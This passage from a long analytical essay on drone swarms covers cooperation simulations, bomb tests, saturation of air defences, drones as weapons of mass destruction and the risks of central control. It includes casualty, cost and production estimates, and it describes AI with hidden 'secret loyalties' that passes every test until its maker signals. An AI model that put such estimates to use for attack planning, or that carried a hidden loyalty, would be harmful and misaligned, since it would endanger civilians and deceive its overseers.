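| 80%, clustered | 4.13 | 4.18 |
| 50%, spread out | 2.72 | 2.70 |
| 80%, spread out | 3.93 | 3.99 |

Cooperation changed the number of targets destroyed by −0.7 to +4 per cent, even though Gillen had tuned the decision rule separately for each scenario. It raised the number of hits by 4 to 7 per cent, but some of the extra hits landed on targets that were already destroyed. The gain is far smaller than in the valley example, probably because each group of four munitions searched the whole battlefield and could find many of the targets without help.

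Cooperation stopped helping as the number of false targets increased. If one munition mistook a harmless object for a target, it could draw others towards the same mistake. Gillen noted that an earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation, had found clear potential in cooperation, but that its simulated battlefield had large clusters of targets and nothing the munitions could attack by mistake.

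In *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Dunkel (2002) compared two kinds of cooperation. In the first, the munitions divided attacks among themselves, but a single munition could identify a target. In the second, they also worked together to identify targets.

| | Independent | Shared attack | Shared identification and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed, no false targets | 2.07 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
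| Targets destroyed, most false targets | 1.39 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Attacks on false targets, most false targets | 3.72 | 0 | 0.41 |

Sharing only the attacks did worst because too many munitions went after the same target. Dunkel chose settings that balanced targets destroyed against false attacks. The zeros appear because, with so many false targets, the best settings prevented the munitions from attacking at all.

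Shared identification did much better once false targets were common. If a munition wrongly accepts 20 per cent of false targets and a second one has to agree, only 4 per cent pass both checks, assuming their errors are independent. But drones running the same software may be fooled by the same shape, and then the second check helps much less.

These figures come from Dunkel's second attempt. In the first, cooperation hadn't increased the number of targets destroyed, and he thought the scoring had encouraged repeated attacks on valuable targets. He changed the scoring and the attack rule, but independent munitions still destroyed slightly more than cooperating ones when there were few false targets. He also assumed that every message reached every munition, which favours cooperation.

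In the third thesis, *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, Gozaydin (2003) similarly found that cooperating munitions destroyed significantly fewer targets but also made significantly fewer false attacks. In Dunkel's and Gozaydin's simulations, the clearest benefit of cooperation was fewer mistakes. That helps an army that wants to avoid hitting civilians or wasting weapons, but it is much less useful to an attacker who will accept any target.

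Newer research often addresses different questions. Many of the studies that Joshi and colleagues review compare mixed swarms with uniform ones, rather than cooperating drones with non-cooperating ones. Karakasis and Saad's mapping simulation is more relevant because it compared linked drones with unlinked ones, and the linked drones did better. But the drones had nothing to attack and were not under fire.

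### Testing cooperation with real bombs

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme tested cooperation with real weapons in 2020 and 2021. Engineers added radios and software to Small Diameter Bombs, a type of guided bomb, so the bombs could coordinate after an aircraft released them.

The first test, with two bombs, was only a partial success because of a software loading error, according to Scott's *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*. The programme's lead investigator said the networking performed well but the bombs missed the desired targets, Defense.info reported in *Air Force Research Lab’s Golden Horde Swarming Weapons*.

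In a test on 19 February 2021, four bombs made contact with one another and identified a target that appeared during the test. They then divided several targets among themselves, following rules people had set in advance, and synchronized their strikes, according to MilitaryLeak's *US Air Force Research Laboratory Completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb* (2021).

In the final test, on 25 May, two F-16 fighters released six bombs at the same time, four from one aircraft and two from the other. The bombs linked up with one another and with a ground station, received new instructions in flight and hit two targets, according to FlightGlobal's *US Air Force completes Golden Horde autonomous bomb testing*. The Air Force's research laboratory said the test met its three objectives (AFRL, 2021).

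The February test is the better evidence for coordination in flight, because bombs with fixed coordinates can't divide up targets that appear after release. In May, the new instructions might explain much of the result, and an operator could also send those to bombs that don't communicate with each other. The tests show that a few weapons can share out targets on an American range. They don't show how many more targets cooperating bombs would destroy than the same number of independent ones, or what would happen if an enemy jammed them.

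### What numbers do without much coordination

Russia's raids on Ukraine test the effect of numbers on a much larger scale. Thomas Withington estimates that about 10 per cent of drones get through. At that rate, about 157 of the 1,567 drones in the record raid of May 2026 would have reached their targets. But his figure is a rough average rather than a count from that night. The raid killed 24 people in Kyiv, though missiles may have caused many of those deaths.

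The same estimate can also be applied to Ukraine's attacks. If Russia intercepted 1,336 drones in one night, as its defence ministry claimed, and these were 90 per cent of the total, then Ukraine launched about 1,484 and 148 got through. Neither calculation measures how much damage each drone did, and a drone that gets past the defences can still miss its target.

Suppose Russia doubled its largest raid, to 3,134 drones. If the defence still stopped 90 per cent, about 313 would get through, twice as many as before. But if the defence was already at its limit and couldn't stop more than 1,410, about 1,724 would get through, 11 times as many. The actual number would probably be somewhere in between. A raid lasts for hours and is spread over many cities, so some defences may be overwhelmed while others have missiles to spare.

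Adding drones can therefore increase the danger suddenly, even if they don't coordinate. A defence's success against one raid is weak evidence that it could handle a raid twice as large.

Iran, like Russia and Ukraine, has launched drones in large numbers. In 2026 it launched thousands at cities, airfields and oil facilities across the Middle East within a few weeks, according to The Straits Times. It is hard to say how effective launching so many was without knowing how many the defenders stopped or what the rest destroyed.

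The Straits Times argues that the large number of small drones in Ukraine has helped defenders, who can watch and strike advancing troops from a safe distance. It suggests that swarms could shift the advantage to attackers by concentrating firepower quickly. Russian commentators' accounts of the Ukrainian strikes of 13 March 2026 fit this idea, since the 300 to 400 drones reportedly hit targets up to 20 km deep and let Ukrainian troops advance rapidly.

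Planners can also concentrate drones without any coordination in flight, and those strikes may have been an example. But advancing troops run into vehicles and positions that nobody knew about before launch, so coordination in flight would probably help them more than it would help a raid on a power station, whose location is fixed.

### Can defences keep up?

Defenders can also buy more or better weapons. Balbuena and colleagues tested several improvements to the destroyer, again with eight attacking drones. Extra rapid-firing guns cut the average number of hits from 3.82 to 2.50, at an estimated cost of $816 million for 62 ships over 12 years, or about $13 million per ship. Adding jammers and radar decoys lowered the average to 1.12 hits but raised the cost to about $46 million per ship.

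An attacker can respond to the extra guns much more cheaply by adding drones. The team's remote-controlled drones used ordinary commercial parts. In the model, adding two drones to the original attack raised the average number of hits by about 1.6, slightly more than the extra guns had reduced it. The comparison isn't exact because the extra guns would also have shot at the two additional drones, but it shows why defenders worry about cost.

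Improving the guns also had diminishing returns. Against ten drones, one large improvement cut the average number of hits from 5.4 to 3.4, and another cut it to 2.0. Even with unrealistically fast and accurate guns, the average was still 1.3, because the ship's sensors didn't detect some drones until they struck.

High-powered microwave weapons, which disrupt or damage electronics with bursts of radio energy, could help defend against mass drone attacks because they can affect many drones at once. In March 2024, General Erik Kurilla, then the commander of US forces in the Middle East, urged the Senate to keep investing in them for this purpose, according to Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat*. He called cheap drones one of the top threats and swarms an even bigger concern.

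His request shows that commanders want these weapons, but not that the weapons can stop a large attack. If they work, they make saturation riskier for the attacker, because a single beam may hit all of twenty drones that arrive close together. The attacker can still send drones from several directions at once, as in the destroyer scenario, and can plan this before launch.

Interceptor drones, which ram attacking drones or explode beside them, increase a defence's capacity without changing how it works. In the earlier saturation example, 12 interceptors could take on the 12 drones the guns could not engage. If each interceptor succeeds 70 per cent of the time, an average of 3.6 drones would still get through. Sending two interceptors after each drone would cut this to about 1.1 but would require 24 interceptors.

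Defenders also have to cover every place an attacker might choose. *Defensive swarm* (Padgett, 2017) found in a simulation at the Naval Postgraduate School that a swarm could deter 95 per cent of attackers if each drone covered no more than 0.18 square miles and at least 40 per cent of the drones were armed. At that density, a 10-square-mile base needs 56 drones, and a 300-square-mile city needs about 1,670. The result is better evidence of how many drones a large area requires than of how well interceptors would catch fast attack drones.

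Interceptors face the same problem as the drones attacking the ten trucks. If twenty interceptors each choose at random among twenty attacking drones, about seven of the attacking drones will not be chased. The attacking side can avoid this problem by assigning targets before launch, because buildings and parked trucks don't move. The defender doesn't know in advance where the attacking drones will be, so it has to assign interceptors to them during the attack. When the attack is on fixed targets, coordination in flight may therefore be more useful to the defender than to the attacker. The defender can also coordinate more easily because it has radars on the ground and shorter communication links over its own territory.

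## Could drones kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, and would they need to be a swarm?

The most serious claims about drones concern attacks on civilians, because most people in a city lack the guns, radars and jammers that warships and air bases have. These claims differ enormously in scale. Kallenborn mentions one or two thousand casualties as possible thresholds for a weapon of mass destruction, though by his figures the atomic bomb killed about 90,000 to 146,000 people in Hiroshima. Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* asks whether drones could kill everyone on Earth.

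### Russell: killing without a person for each weapon

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, calls a weapon scalable if an attacker can do more harm just by having more of it. A million Kalashnikov rifles need a million soldiers to carry them and almost a whole state to support those soldiers, but a million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to acquire and program them. Russell thinks this would shift power from states to terrorists and criminal groups.

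*Slaughterbots* came out the following year. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wrote a one-page outline for the film, but little of it survived in the script. He later compared such weapons to Google, which answers billions of queries by adding computers rather than people, and called the military equivalent "scalable death" in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021).

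An attack with 10,000 drones at once needs 10,000 pilots if each pilot can fly one drone at a time, but it needs no pilots if each drone finds its own victims. The danger Russell describes therefore comes from onboard AI, which lets a small group use a very large number of drones. The drones don't have to coordinate, because each can attack on its own.

But planners can already send hundreds of one-way drones to stored coordinates without pilots or onboard target selection. Target selection adds the ability to find people whose location nobody knew at launch. Russell also underestimates the workforce, since people still have to build, store, charge, check and launch the drones. Even with Swarmer's software, a strike needs a crew of three.

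### Kallenborn: no ceiling on casualties

The US government alone uses 20 definitions of a weapon of mass destruction, so Kallenborn looks instead at why people treat these weapons as different. He finds three reasons: they do far more harm than other weapons, they can't spare civilians, and they kill in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation.

Drones kill in familiar ways. Enough of them can meet any threshold of harm, although he rates them less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. Whether they can spare civilians depends on who chooses the targets. He sees no moral difference between drones and other long-range weapons when people choose, but drones that choose their own targets can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He concludes that only armed, fully autonomous swarms qualify as weapons of mass destruction.

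Kallenborn's argument that drones could be weapons of mass destruction depends little on coordination. In his article for the Modern War Institute, he says that if all 2,018 drones in Intel's largest display had carried bombs, they could certainly have caused mass casualties, even though they were not a swarm by his definition. He also accepts that any autonomous weapon capable of mass casualties could qualify as a weapon of mass destruction, whether or not it belongs to a swarm. The harm comes from the number of drones, and their onboard AI accounts for the failure to spare civilians. Swarms matter to his argument mainly because he thinks people could not control a very large one, so its drones would have to choose their own targets.

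His reasoning suggests that independent drones would be easier to scale up. He says the main limit on a swarm's size is managing the information its members exchange, and independent drones don't exchange any.

Better recognition software would weaken the case for calling these swarms weapons of mass destruction, but it would not remove the danger. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Kallenborn discusses, argues that robots might one day distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people can. An army could use that ability to spare civilians, but an attacker could also use it to find and kill them. Kallenborn warns that some states might use drones for genocide.

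Even so, he thinks swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent. A deterrent has to be reliable, because an enemy who expects to stop the attack has little reason to fear it. Researchers at Bard College counted 537 products for countering flying drones, and armies can also use ordinary guns and nets. A state that threatens to get 1,000 drones through to a city would need to launch 10,000 if one in ten gets through, but 100,000 if only one in a hundred does. It can't be sure of the success rate without attacking, and its enemy may believe the lower rate.

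Kallenborn nevertheless expects swarms to be highly effective against crowds of civilians. The two conclusions are compatible because an attacker planning a massacre can choose an unprepared target, whereas a deterrent has to work even against a state that has prepared for it.

### Choussat: killing at random needs less AI

Choussat (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that drones could become weapons of mass destruction before they are good enough to replace human pilots in battle. A battlefield drone has to avoid hitting its own side, see through camouflage and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, but a drone used to kill people indiscriminately doesn't need to do any of these things.

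According to Choussat, drones that explore buildings and find people have existed since at least 2022, but they typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Much of that money pays for the ability to return and report. He thinks a disposable version for attacking civilians could cost a few thousand dollars within years, if it doesn't already.

In his scenario, an attacker releases a large number of small drones over a city, and each searches for people on its own. He expects the aftermath to be worse than the initial attack because, as long as some drones remained active, survivors could not safely go out for food or medical help, and rescuers could not reach them.

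The drones in Choussat's scenario hardly coordinate. They try to spread out, and the attacker may add a few specialised drones to help the others, but they don't need to share targets, agree on a plan or obey a controller during the attack. An attacker could even skip the spreading out and accept that some drones would end up in the same place. Choussat calls this a swarm, but the danger he describes comes from large numbers and fairly crude onboard AI. He lists cooperation between drones among the things that make battlefield autonomy difficult.

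He claims that only integration remains to be solved, but integration involves a lot of work. Small drones have flown by themselves, larger ones have mapped buildings, and software has recognised people. Making one cheap machine do all of this, thousands of times over and in bad weather, is harder than demonstrating each ability separately. A Russian Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall despite having onboard target selection.

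Critics have also asked why anyone would want such a weapon. They argue that states willing to kill civilians at random can already bomb or besiege a city, but lack a way to kill only their enemies. Choussat answers that drones would be easier to control than other weapons. Chemical weapons are hard to spread across a city and biological weapons can harm the side that uses them, but he thinks drones could threaten a whole city without spreading beyond it. He expects them to appeal most to weaker states that want a deterrent but have no nuclear weapons.

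Kallenborn's point about reliability is a problem for that use. A state could demonstrate its drones at a test site, but this wouldn't show how many would survive a real city's defences. The state would also need factories and extensive testing, which other governments might notice. These obstacles make a small group's secret programme less likely than a state's open or partly open one.

### Scharre's four objections

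Paul Scharre dismissed *Slaughterbots* as science fiction in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which his think tank, CNAS, excerpted. He accepted that the basic technology existed but disputed four assumptions about how people would use it. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes all four in full. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered him in January 2018, and the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long passages of their reply.

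Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell and his co-authors replied that the American Switchblade, a small attack drone designed to kill soldiers, was already in mass production and that its users could use it against civilians. They expected an arms race to make such drones smaller, cheaper and far more numerous.

Both sides were partly right. Military demand did lead to production on a huge scale, but Ukraine built its drones to fight an army. Russia has killed civilians in drone attacks, but this doesn't show that it has built a drone force to kill as many civilians as possible. Choussat agrees that most countries have little reason to build such a force. The worry is that a state with the factories could change its mind faster than other countries could prepare.

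**Would defences work?** Scharre called the idea that people would be helpless a "farce" and said that even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he added that people have more reason to invest in countermeasures as a threat grows. Russell and his co-authors pointed to the Blitz, the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that Britain had every reason to find a defence, yet its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective after 40,000 bomber sorties.

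The Blitz comparison now looks too pessimistic for long-range drones, since defences in well-protected areas of Russia and Ukraine stop about 90 per cent of them, by rough estimates. The comparison seems more accurate for small drones at the front, where fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance have made jamming less effective. Ukraine has hung nets over miles of road, which supports Scharre's point about simple barriers. But defenders have to put nets up before an attack, and a city has far more to cover than a supply road.

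Scharre thought that governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, but not the parts and software for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. Russell and his co-authors replied that mass-produced weapons would leak onto the black market and might cost less than an AK-47. They cited an estimate that the Islamic State (ISIS) had a budget of $2 billion in 2015. At $1,000 per drone, that would buy 2 million drones if the group could find sellers and spent its entire budget on them.

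Armed groups have since obtained more capable drones, reportedly including the fibre-optic models used in Mali. The parts for onboard AI are widely available, as the Nvidia computers in Russia's Molniyas show. In the 2021 podcast, Russell noted that there are 75 million Kalashnikovs in private hands and expected small autonomous drones to spread in the same way. Kallenborn agreed about small drones, but thought larger swarms combining different kinds of vehicles would mostly stay with advanced states. So far, there is much better evidence that armed groups are getting drones than that they are getting large stocks of autonomous ones.

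**Could terrorists use thousands at once?** Russell and his co-authors argued that autonomy would let small groups attack on a scale that now requires an army. But a group that has the weapons may not be able to use them. Kallenborn's example in the Future of Life Institute podcast is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The cult had perhaps a billion dollars and had tried to make a deadly toxin, but a member who fell into a vat of what it thought was the toxin came out unharmed. Russell answered that terrorists would not have to develop their own autonomous drones, because several companies sell them, whereas no company sells biological weapons.

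The known attacks are small by comparison. During the battle for Mosul, ISIS carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a month, but not all at once. In January 2018, Syrian rebels launched a group of home-made drones at Russian forces in Syria. Kallenborn puts the number at 13 in his study and 10 in his article, while Turchin says 31. Russia said it stopped them all. The rebels claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn could not confirm this. Even Ukraine, a state at war, used only 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb. The attacks so far support Scharre on this objection.

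### From "no upper limit" to an actual attack

Kallenborn is right that adding drones can raise the possible death toll past any threshold, but the number an attacker would need in practice depends on how many fail along the way. Suppose an attack has five stages, from leaving the factory to killing someone, and each drone that completes all five kills one person. An attack with 10,000 drones then kills about 3,300 people if 80 per cent of the remaining drones succeed at each stage, but only about 310 if 50 per cent do. Nobody has measured these rates for an attack of this kind, and modest differences in them determine whether the attack crosses Kallenborn's threshold.

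Production is the easiest obstacle to quantify. The table assumes that one drone in ten kills one person and compares the number of drones needed with the nearly 2 million of all kinds that Ukraine built in 2024.

| Deaths | Drones needed | Time to build them at Ukraine's 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | About 2 days |
| 100,000, roughly the toll at Hiroshima | 1 million | About 6 months |
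| 10 billion, slightly more than everyone alive | 100 billion | About 50,000 years |

In 2019, Russell told Breaking Defense that people could already build a working prototype and that mass production was the remaining barrier. An undated article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued that such weapons would not be hard to mass-produce. A state at war can clearly build enough ordinary drones, but it is less clear that it could build enough drones that find people by themselves. Ukraine bought very few AI-enhanced drones in 2024 compared with the total number of drones it produced, and most AI-enhanced drones still relied on a pilot to choose the target.

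Price matters as much as output. In *Slaughterbots*, a salesman claims that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city. That sum buys about 830,000 drones at $30 each, which Turchin gives as the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018. It buys 12,500 at $2,000 each, which is closer to what Choussat expects for a drone that can search a building. The salesman's claim is much harder to believe at the higher price.

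Moving and launching thousands of drones takes people, space and time. EHang Egret's display of 22,580 drones shows that one computer can manage a launch on that scale, but its staff had a prepared site and no enemy. Russia had its own territory from which to launch its record raid. A secret group would have to hide its drones, keep them working and trust everyone involved, and each of these gets harder as the stockpile grows. Russell's proposed treaty depends on large efforts being harder to hide than small ones. He accepts that no inspector could find everyone who builds a few drones, but thinks inspectors could detect secret mass production.

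Energy limits how much of a city each drone can search. According to Choussat, a small drone carrying explosives usually flies for about 15 minutes and a tiny reconnaissance drone for about half an hour, though wind and cold can shorten these times. A larger drone can carry more energy, but it costs more and is easier to detect. Choussat thinks attackers could get around the limit without better batteries, but his examples of how to do so come from separate uses of drones, and nobody has combined them in an attack on a city.

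Defence is the hardest obstacle to estimate. Defenders can still shoot down or net a drone that has no link to jam. Buildings give people some shelter but also block defenders' view of the drones. Surprise would help the attacker most in the first attack. Breaking Defense compares this with the hijackings of 11 September 2001, a method that might work only once because people change their defences afterwards.

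Russia's raids on Ukraine show that a large number of drones can kill relatively few people. Its record raid killed one person in Kyiv for every 65 drones launched. At that rate, an attacker would need about 65,000 drones to kill 1,000 people. This estimate is rough because the drones attacked targets across Ukraine, missiles may have caused many of the deaths, and Russia may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible. Small drones that searched for people might kill at a much higher rate.

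The fighting at the front is a better guide to what those drones could do. Small drones have killed and wounded very large numbers of soldiers there, mostly one or a few at a time. But these casualties were spread over years and a long front, and each drone usually had its own pilot. No known attack has killed that many people in a few hours without pilots. Nor has any shown that thousands of drones can find people by themselves, that they can keep a city under siege, or that coordinating them would raise the death toll.

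### What coordination could add

An attacker trying to kill at random in an undefended city would gain little from coordinating the drones, because there are people almost everywhere. Coordination might help more against a defended city, where the drones could share sensor data and adjust to losses.

Coordination could make accidental mass killing more likely. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn warned that a drone could mistake civilians for soldiers and pass the mistake on to all the others. Suppose 10,000 drones each have a 0.1 per cent chance of making such a mistake. If they act independently, about ten will do so. At least one mistake is almost certain, and if every drone trusts every report, that one mistake could lead thousands of them to attack civilians.

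Communication can also prevent mistakes, as it did when Dunkel's simulated munitions identified targets together. Whether it prevents more mistakes than it causes depends on whether the drones check one another's reports or simply act on them.

### Could drones threaten humanity as a whole?

In a deliberately simple calculation from around 2018, Turchin estimated that killing 10 billion people with one $30 drone each would cost $300 billion, even if every drone worked, reached its victim and met no defence. He concluded that the drones of the time posed no risk of extinction and asked what would have to change.

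His list of conditions is demanding. Drones would have to cost less than $10, perhaps less than $1, and reach people more than 1,000 km away. They would have to get past defences almost everywhere. Some state would have to build enormous numbers of them, probably during an arms race or a world war, and someone or something would have to use them against civilians. All of this would have to happen before much more capable AI arrived and changed the situation.

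Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1 per cent. He gives no time frame and doesn't calculate the figure from the separate conditions that extinction would require. Five independent conditions, each 40 per cent likely, would give the same result, but so would many other combinations, and the conditions aren't fully independent because an arms race would make several of them more likely at once. The estimate is best read as his judgement that extinction is possible but unlikely. His suggestion that states could build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s looks far-fetched, given that Ukraine builds 2 million a year.

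He thinks it much more likely that drones would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. In such a war, drones wouldn't have to reach everyone, because they would add to the damage from other weapons. It would be hard to say how much of the catastrophe they caused.

Turchin says that the main power of drones lies in acting as swarms, but he bases his calculation on the number of drones, their prices and distances. Cooperation matters in it mainly for getting through defences. His extinction scenario also includes an accidental command that sends a huge stockpile of drones to attack all humans. Those drones could be simple and ignore one another, as long as they all obeyed the same order.

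## What dangers come from central control rather than from the drones?

In Turchin's scenario of an accidental command, the danger depends more on who or what gives the order and whether anyone can stop it than on the drones.

### An army that doesn't refuse orders

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, imagines an extreme case in which powerful AI controls millions or billions of armed drones locally and an even more powerful AI coordinates them across the world. This is the hierarchy that Scharre described, with AI in place of the officers. Amodei thinks such a force might beat any army, and could also suppress dissent at home by following every citizen.

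The force is hypothetical. Amodei's essay defines "powerful AI" as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He says they could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

His main fear, which would apply to a much smaller force, is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", meaning that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and many of them have limits to how inhumane they will be.

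A ruler who wants to seize a parliament with soldiers has to pass the order through generals and junior officers to the troops. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. The ruler also has to tell some of them in advance, which risks a leak. Fear that the troops won't obey may be enough to make the ruler drop the plan. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But soldiers sometimes obey, as Chinese troops did when they fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989.

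Suppose a coup needs 50 commanders, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If drones reduce the number of people needed to three, the chance that all of them obey rises to 73 per cent. Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent, and a single refusal may not stop a coup. But replacing commanders with drones still leaves fewer people who could refuse.

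With Swarmer's software, three people today run up to eight drones. At that ratio, 10,000 drones would need 3,750 people. A handful of people could use a drone army by themselves only if software replaced most of the planners, navigators and pilots as well as the soldiers.

More reliable drones would kill fewer people by accident, but they would also be easier for whoever controls them to misuse. Suppose every drone obeys its orders, recognises its targets correctly, hits nobody else and never breaks down. If a president orders the drones to surround the parliament and shoot anyone who leaves, they will do it without a mistake, whereas a soldier might see that the order is unlawful and refuse. This misuse doesn't require the drones to coordinate with one another, because a central controller could send each one to a different address.

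The research organisation Forethought published a paper on AI-enabled coups in 2025 that explains how a small group might gain this kind of control. One of its authors, Tom Davidson, discusses three threats in a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*:

- **Singular loyalties:** a leader openly replaces soldiers or officials with AI that obeys the leader personally.
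- **Secret loyalties:** someone who builds the AI hides an instruction in it to serve them, without the buyer's knowledge.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group has much more capable AI than anyone else and uses it to plan a coup or design weapons.

Secret loyalties would be especially hard to find in a drone force, because the drones could pass every test and exercise until their maker gave a signal.

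Davidson puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years, or about 0.35 per cent a year if the risk is constant. This estimate is a judgement about something that has never happened, and it covers AI of every kind without separating out the risk from drones.

Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI. Democracies have safeguards against using the army on their own people, but he thinks someone could use AI to get around them because so few people are needed to operate it. He also lists AI companies as a risk. He supports arming democracies with AI and says his company considers it important to supply their defence and intelligence agencies, so he has a stake in the question.

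Nuclear weapons might deter a country from conquering others with drones, but Amodei warns that powerful AI might weaken this deterrent by finding nuclear submarines or disabling the satellites that detect launches. Nuclear deterrence also wouldn't protect citizens whose own government turned the drones on them. Amodei doubts that other countries could defend themselves with their own drones unless they had equally powerful AI. Even if several countries had such AI, each could still repress its own population.

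A more practical objection is that people still have to charge, arm, repair and transport the drones, and they can refuse too. This limits any large force, but it is a weaker check than a soldier's refusal, because a technician who charges a drone may not know what it will be used for. By the time the technicians learn of the order and stop work, the drones may already have carried it out.

Amodei doesn't want to ban autonomous weapons altogether, because he thinks they could help defend democracies such as Taiwan. He suggests closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. If a large drone operation needed approval from a judge or a parliamentary committee, someone outside the chain of command could refuse. But this works only if the software rejects orders without that approval and nobody can secretly change it.

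### The same fault in every drone

A force can also get out of control without anyone intending to misuse it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in all others of the same type. Such a shared flaw could lead to a common-mode failure, in which one event makes several seemingly independent systems fail.

His example from outside warfare is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its backup generators started as planned. The tsunami that followed was more than 40 feet high. It came over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at once. Having 13 generators protected the plant against the failure of any one, but most stood on low ground behind the same wall.

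A military example comes closer to a drone fleet. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line, according to a retired general whom Scharre cites. The aircraft were nearly lost as a result. The fault could affect all eight jets without any communication between them because they ran the same software and met the same conditions.

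Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking its own side during a battle. On average, ten will do so. If their errors are independent, the number will nearly always be close to ten, and the chance that all 1,000 attack their own side is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰. If one shared fault causes all the errors, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no drone attacks its own side and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

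Most real fleets would fall somewhere between these extremes. The typical distance from the average, called the standard deviation, is:

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here n is the number of drones and p is each one's chance of failing. The correlation ρ is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if all the drones fail together.

| Correlation between failures | Average number of failures | Standard deviation |
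|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 |

Even a weak correlation between drone failures makes the outcome about ten times as variable. An army that measures only the average failure rate can't tell a fleet whose drones fail together from one whose drones fail independently. Testing may also miss a shared fault that appears only in unusual conditions, such as in a place where nobody tested the software.

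Testing can't find every software error. Scharre reports that software typically contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and that rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. At the lower rates, a program of a million lines would still have 100 to 500 errors, and although most errors are harmless, nobody knows in advance which ones will cause harm.

The damage from a fault also depends on how long the weapon can act before someone corrects it. An American HARM missile flies towards a known or likely radar for about four and a half minutes. An Israeli Harpy can search for a radar for more than two and a half hours. If both used the same faulty recognition software, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find the wrong target. After the first mistake, operators could stop launching Harpies, but they might not be able to recall those already in the air.

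Scharre thinks people protect against mass failure because they make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same error at once. But people can also share a weakness. In one of two accidents he describes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The operator trusted the machine and approved the shot, which killed the crew. Army investigators blamed a culture of trusting the system without question.

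After that accident, Patriot crews kept their systems on standby. About a week later, a battery falsely detected a missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator made the battery ready to fire without realising that it would then fire automatically, and its missile killed an American pilot. These accidents were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. If everyone approves what the same software recommends, human approval doesn't stop them from all making the same error.

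*AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), a study by the American research organisation CNA, is more sceptical about the danger. It found that common fears about military AI either didn't match the technology or ignored how armies use weapons. Armies fire weapons as part of a larger process, in which people can catch mistakes at several stages, so CNA rated the risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire from these feared problems as low. This argument is persuasive for a single drone whose target someone checks. It is less reassuring for 1,000 drones that launch together and choose their own targets, which nobody was using in 2018.

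Another reason for doubt is that many faults only make a drone useless. The F-22s' computers failed, but the planes didn't attack anyone. A fault causes a catastrophe only if the drones keep flying with working weapons and attack the wrong targets. Misrecognition could cause this, as when drones in the Pentagon's Swarm Forge competition proposed attacking civilian pickups. Every drone with the same recognition software might have done the same.

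An army can reduce the risk by using different software in different drones. Suppose it divides the 1,000 drones equally among five programs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault that affects all the drones running it. The chance that at least one program fails rises to about 5 per cent, but each failure affects only 200 drones. The chance that all 1,000 fail drops to one in 10 billion. The benefit shrinks if the developers trained their programs on the same images or used the same chip.

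A live central controller adds another shared weakness, since one wrong order can reach every drone. Removing the controller doesn't fix a fault in the software they share, so a thousand drones that never communicate can still make the same mistake.

### What an intruder gains from the controller

An intruder who takes over the central controller can give orders to every drone it controls, rather than gaining the single weapon that comes with taking over one drone. The drones can't detect the intrusion, because the orders come from the controller in the correct format. The intruder also learns where the drones are and what their commanders plan to do, and can send the commanders false reports while the attack is under way.

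An intruder who took over central control might defeat the army that owns the drones just by ordering them to land at the start of an invasion, without making them attack anyone. Starlink showed how many machines one control point can affect at once when it shut off Russia's smuggled terminals, though this wasn't a break-in, since Starlink controls the network.

Scharre describes two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely control the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars on the road. If one autonomous weapon has a weakness like this, others of the same type probably have it too. An intruder could therefore attack a whole fleet even if it had no central controller, but would have to reach each drone separately. If the fleet had a central controller, the intruder could reach all the drones through it.

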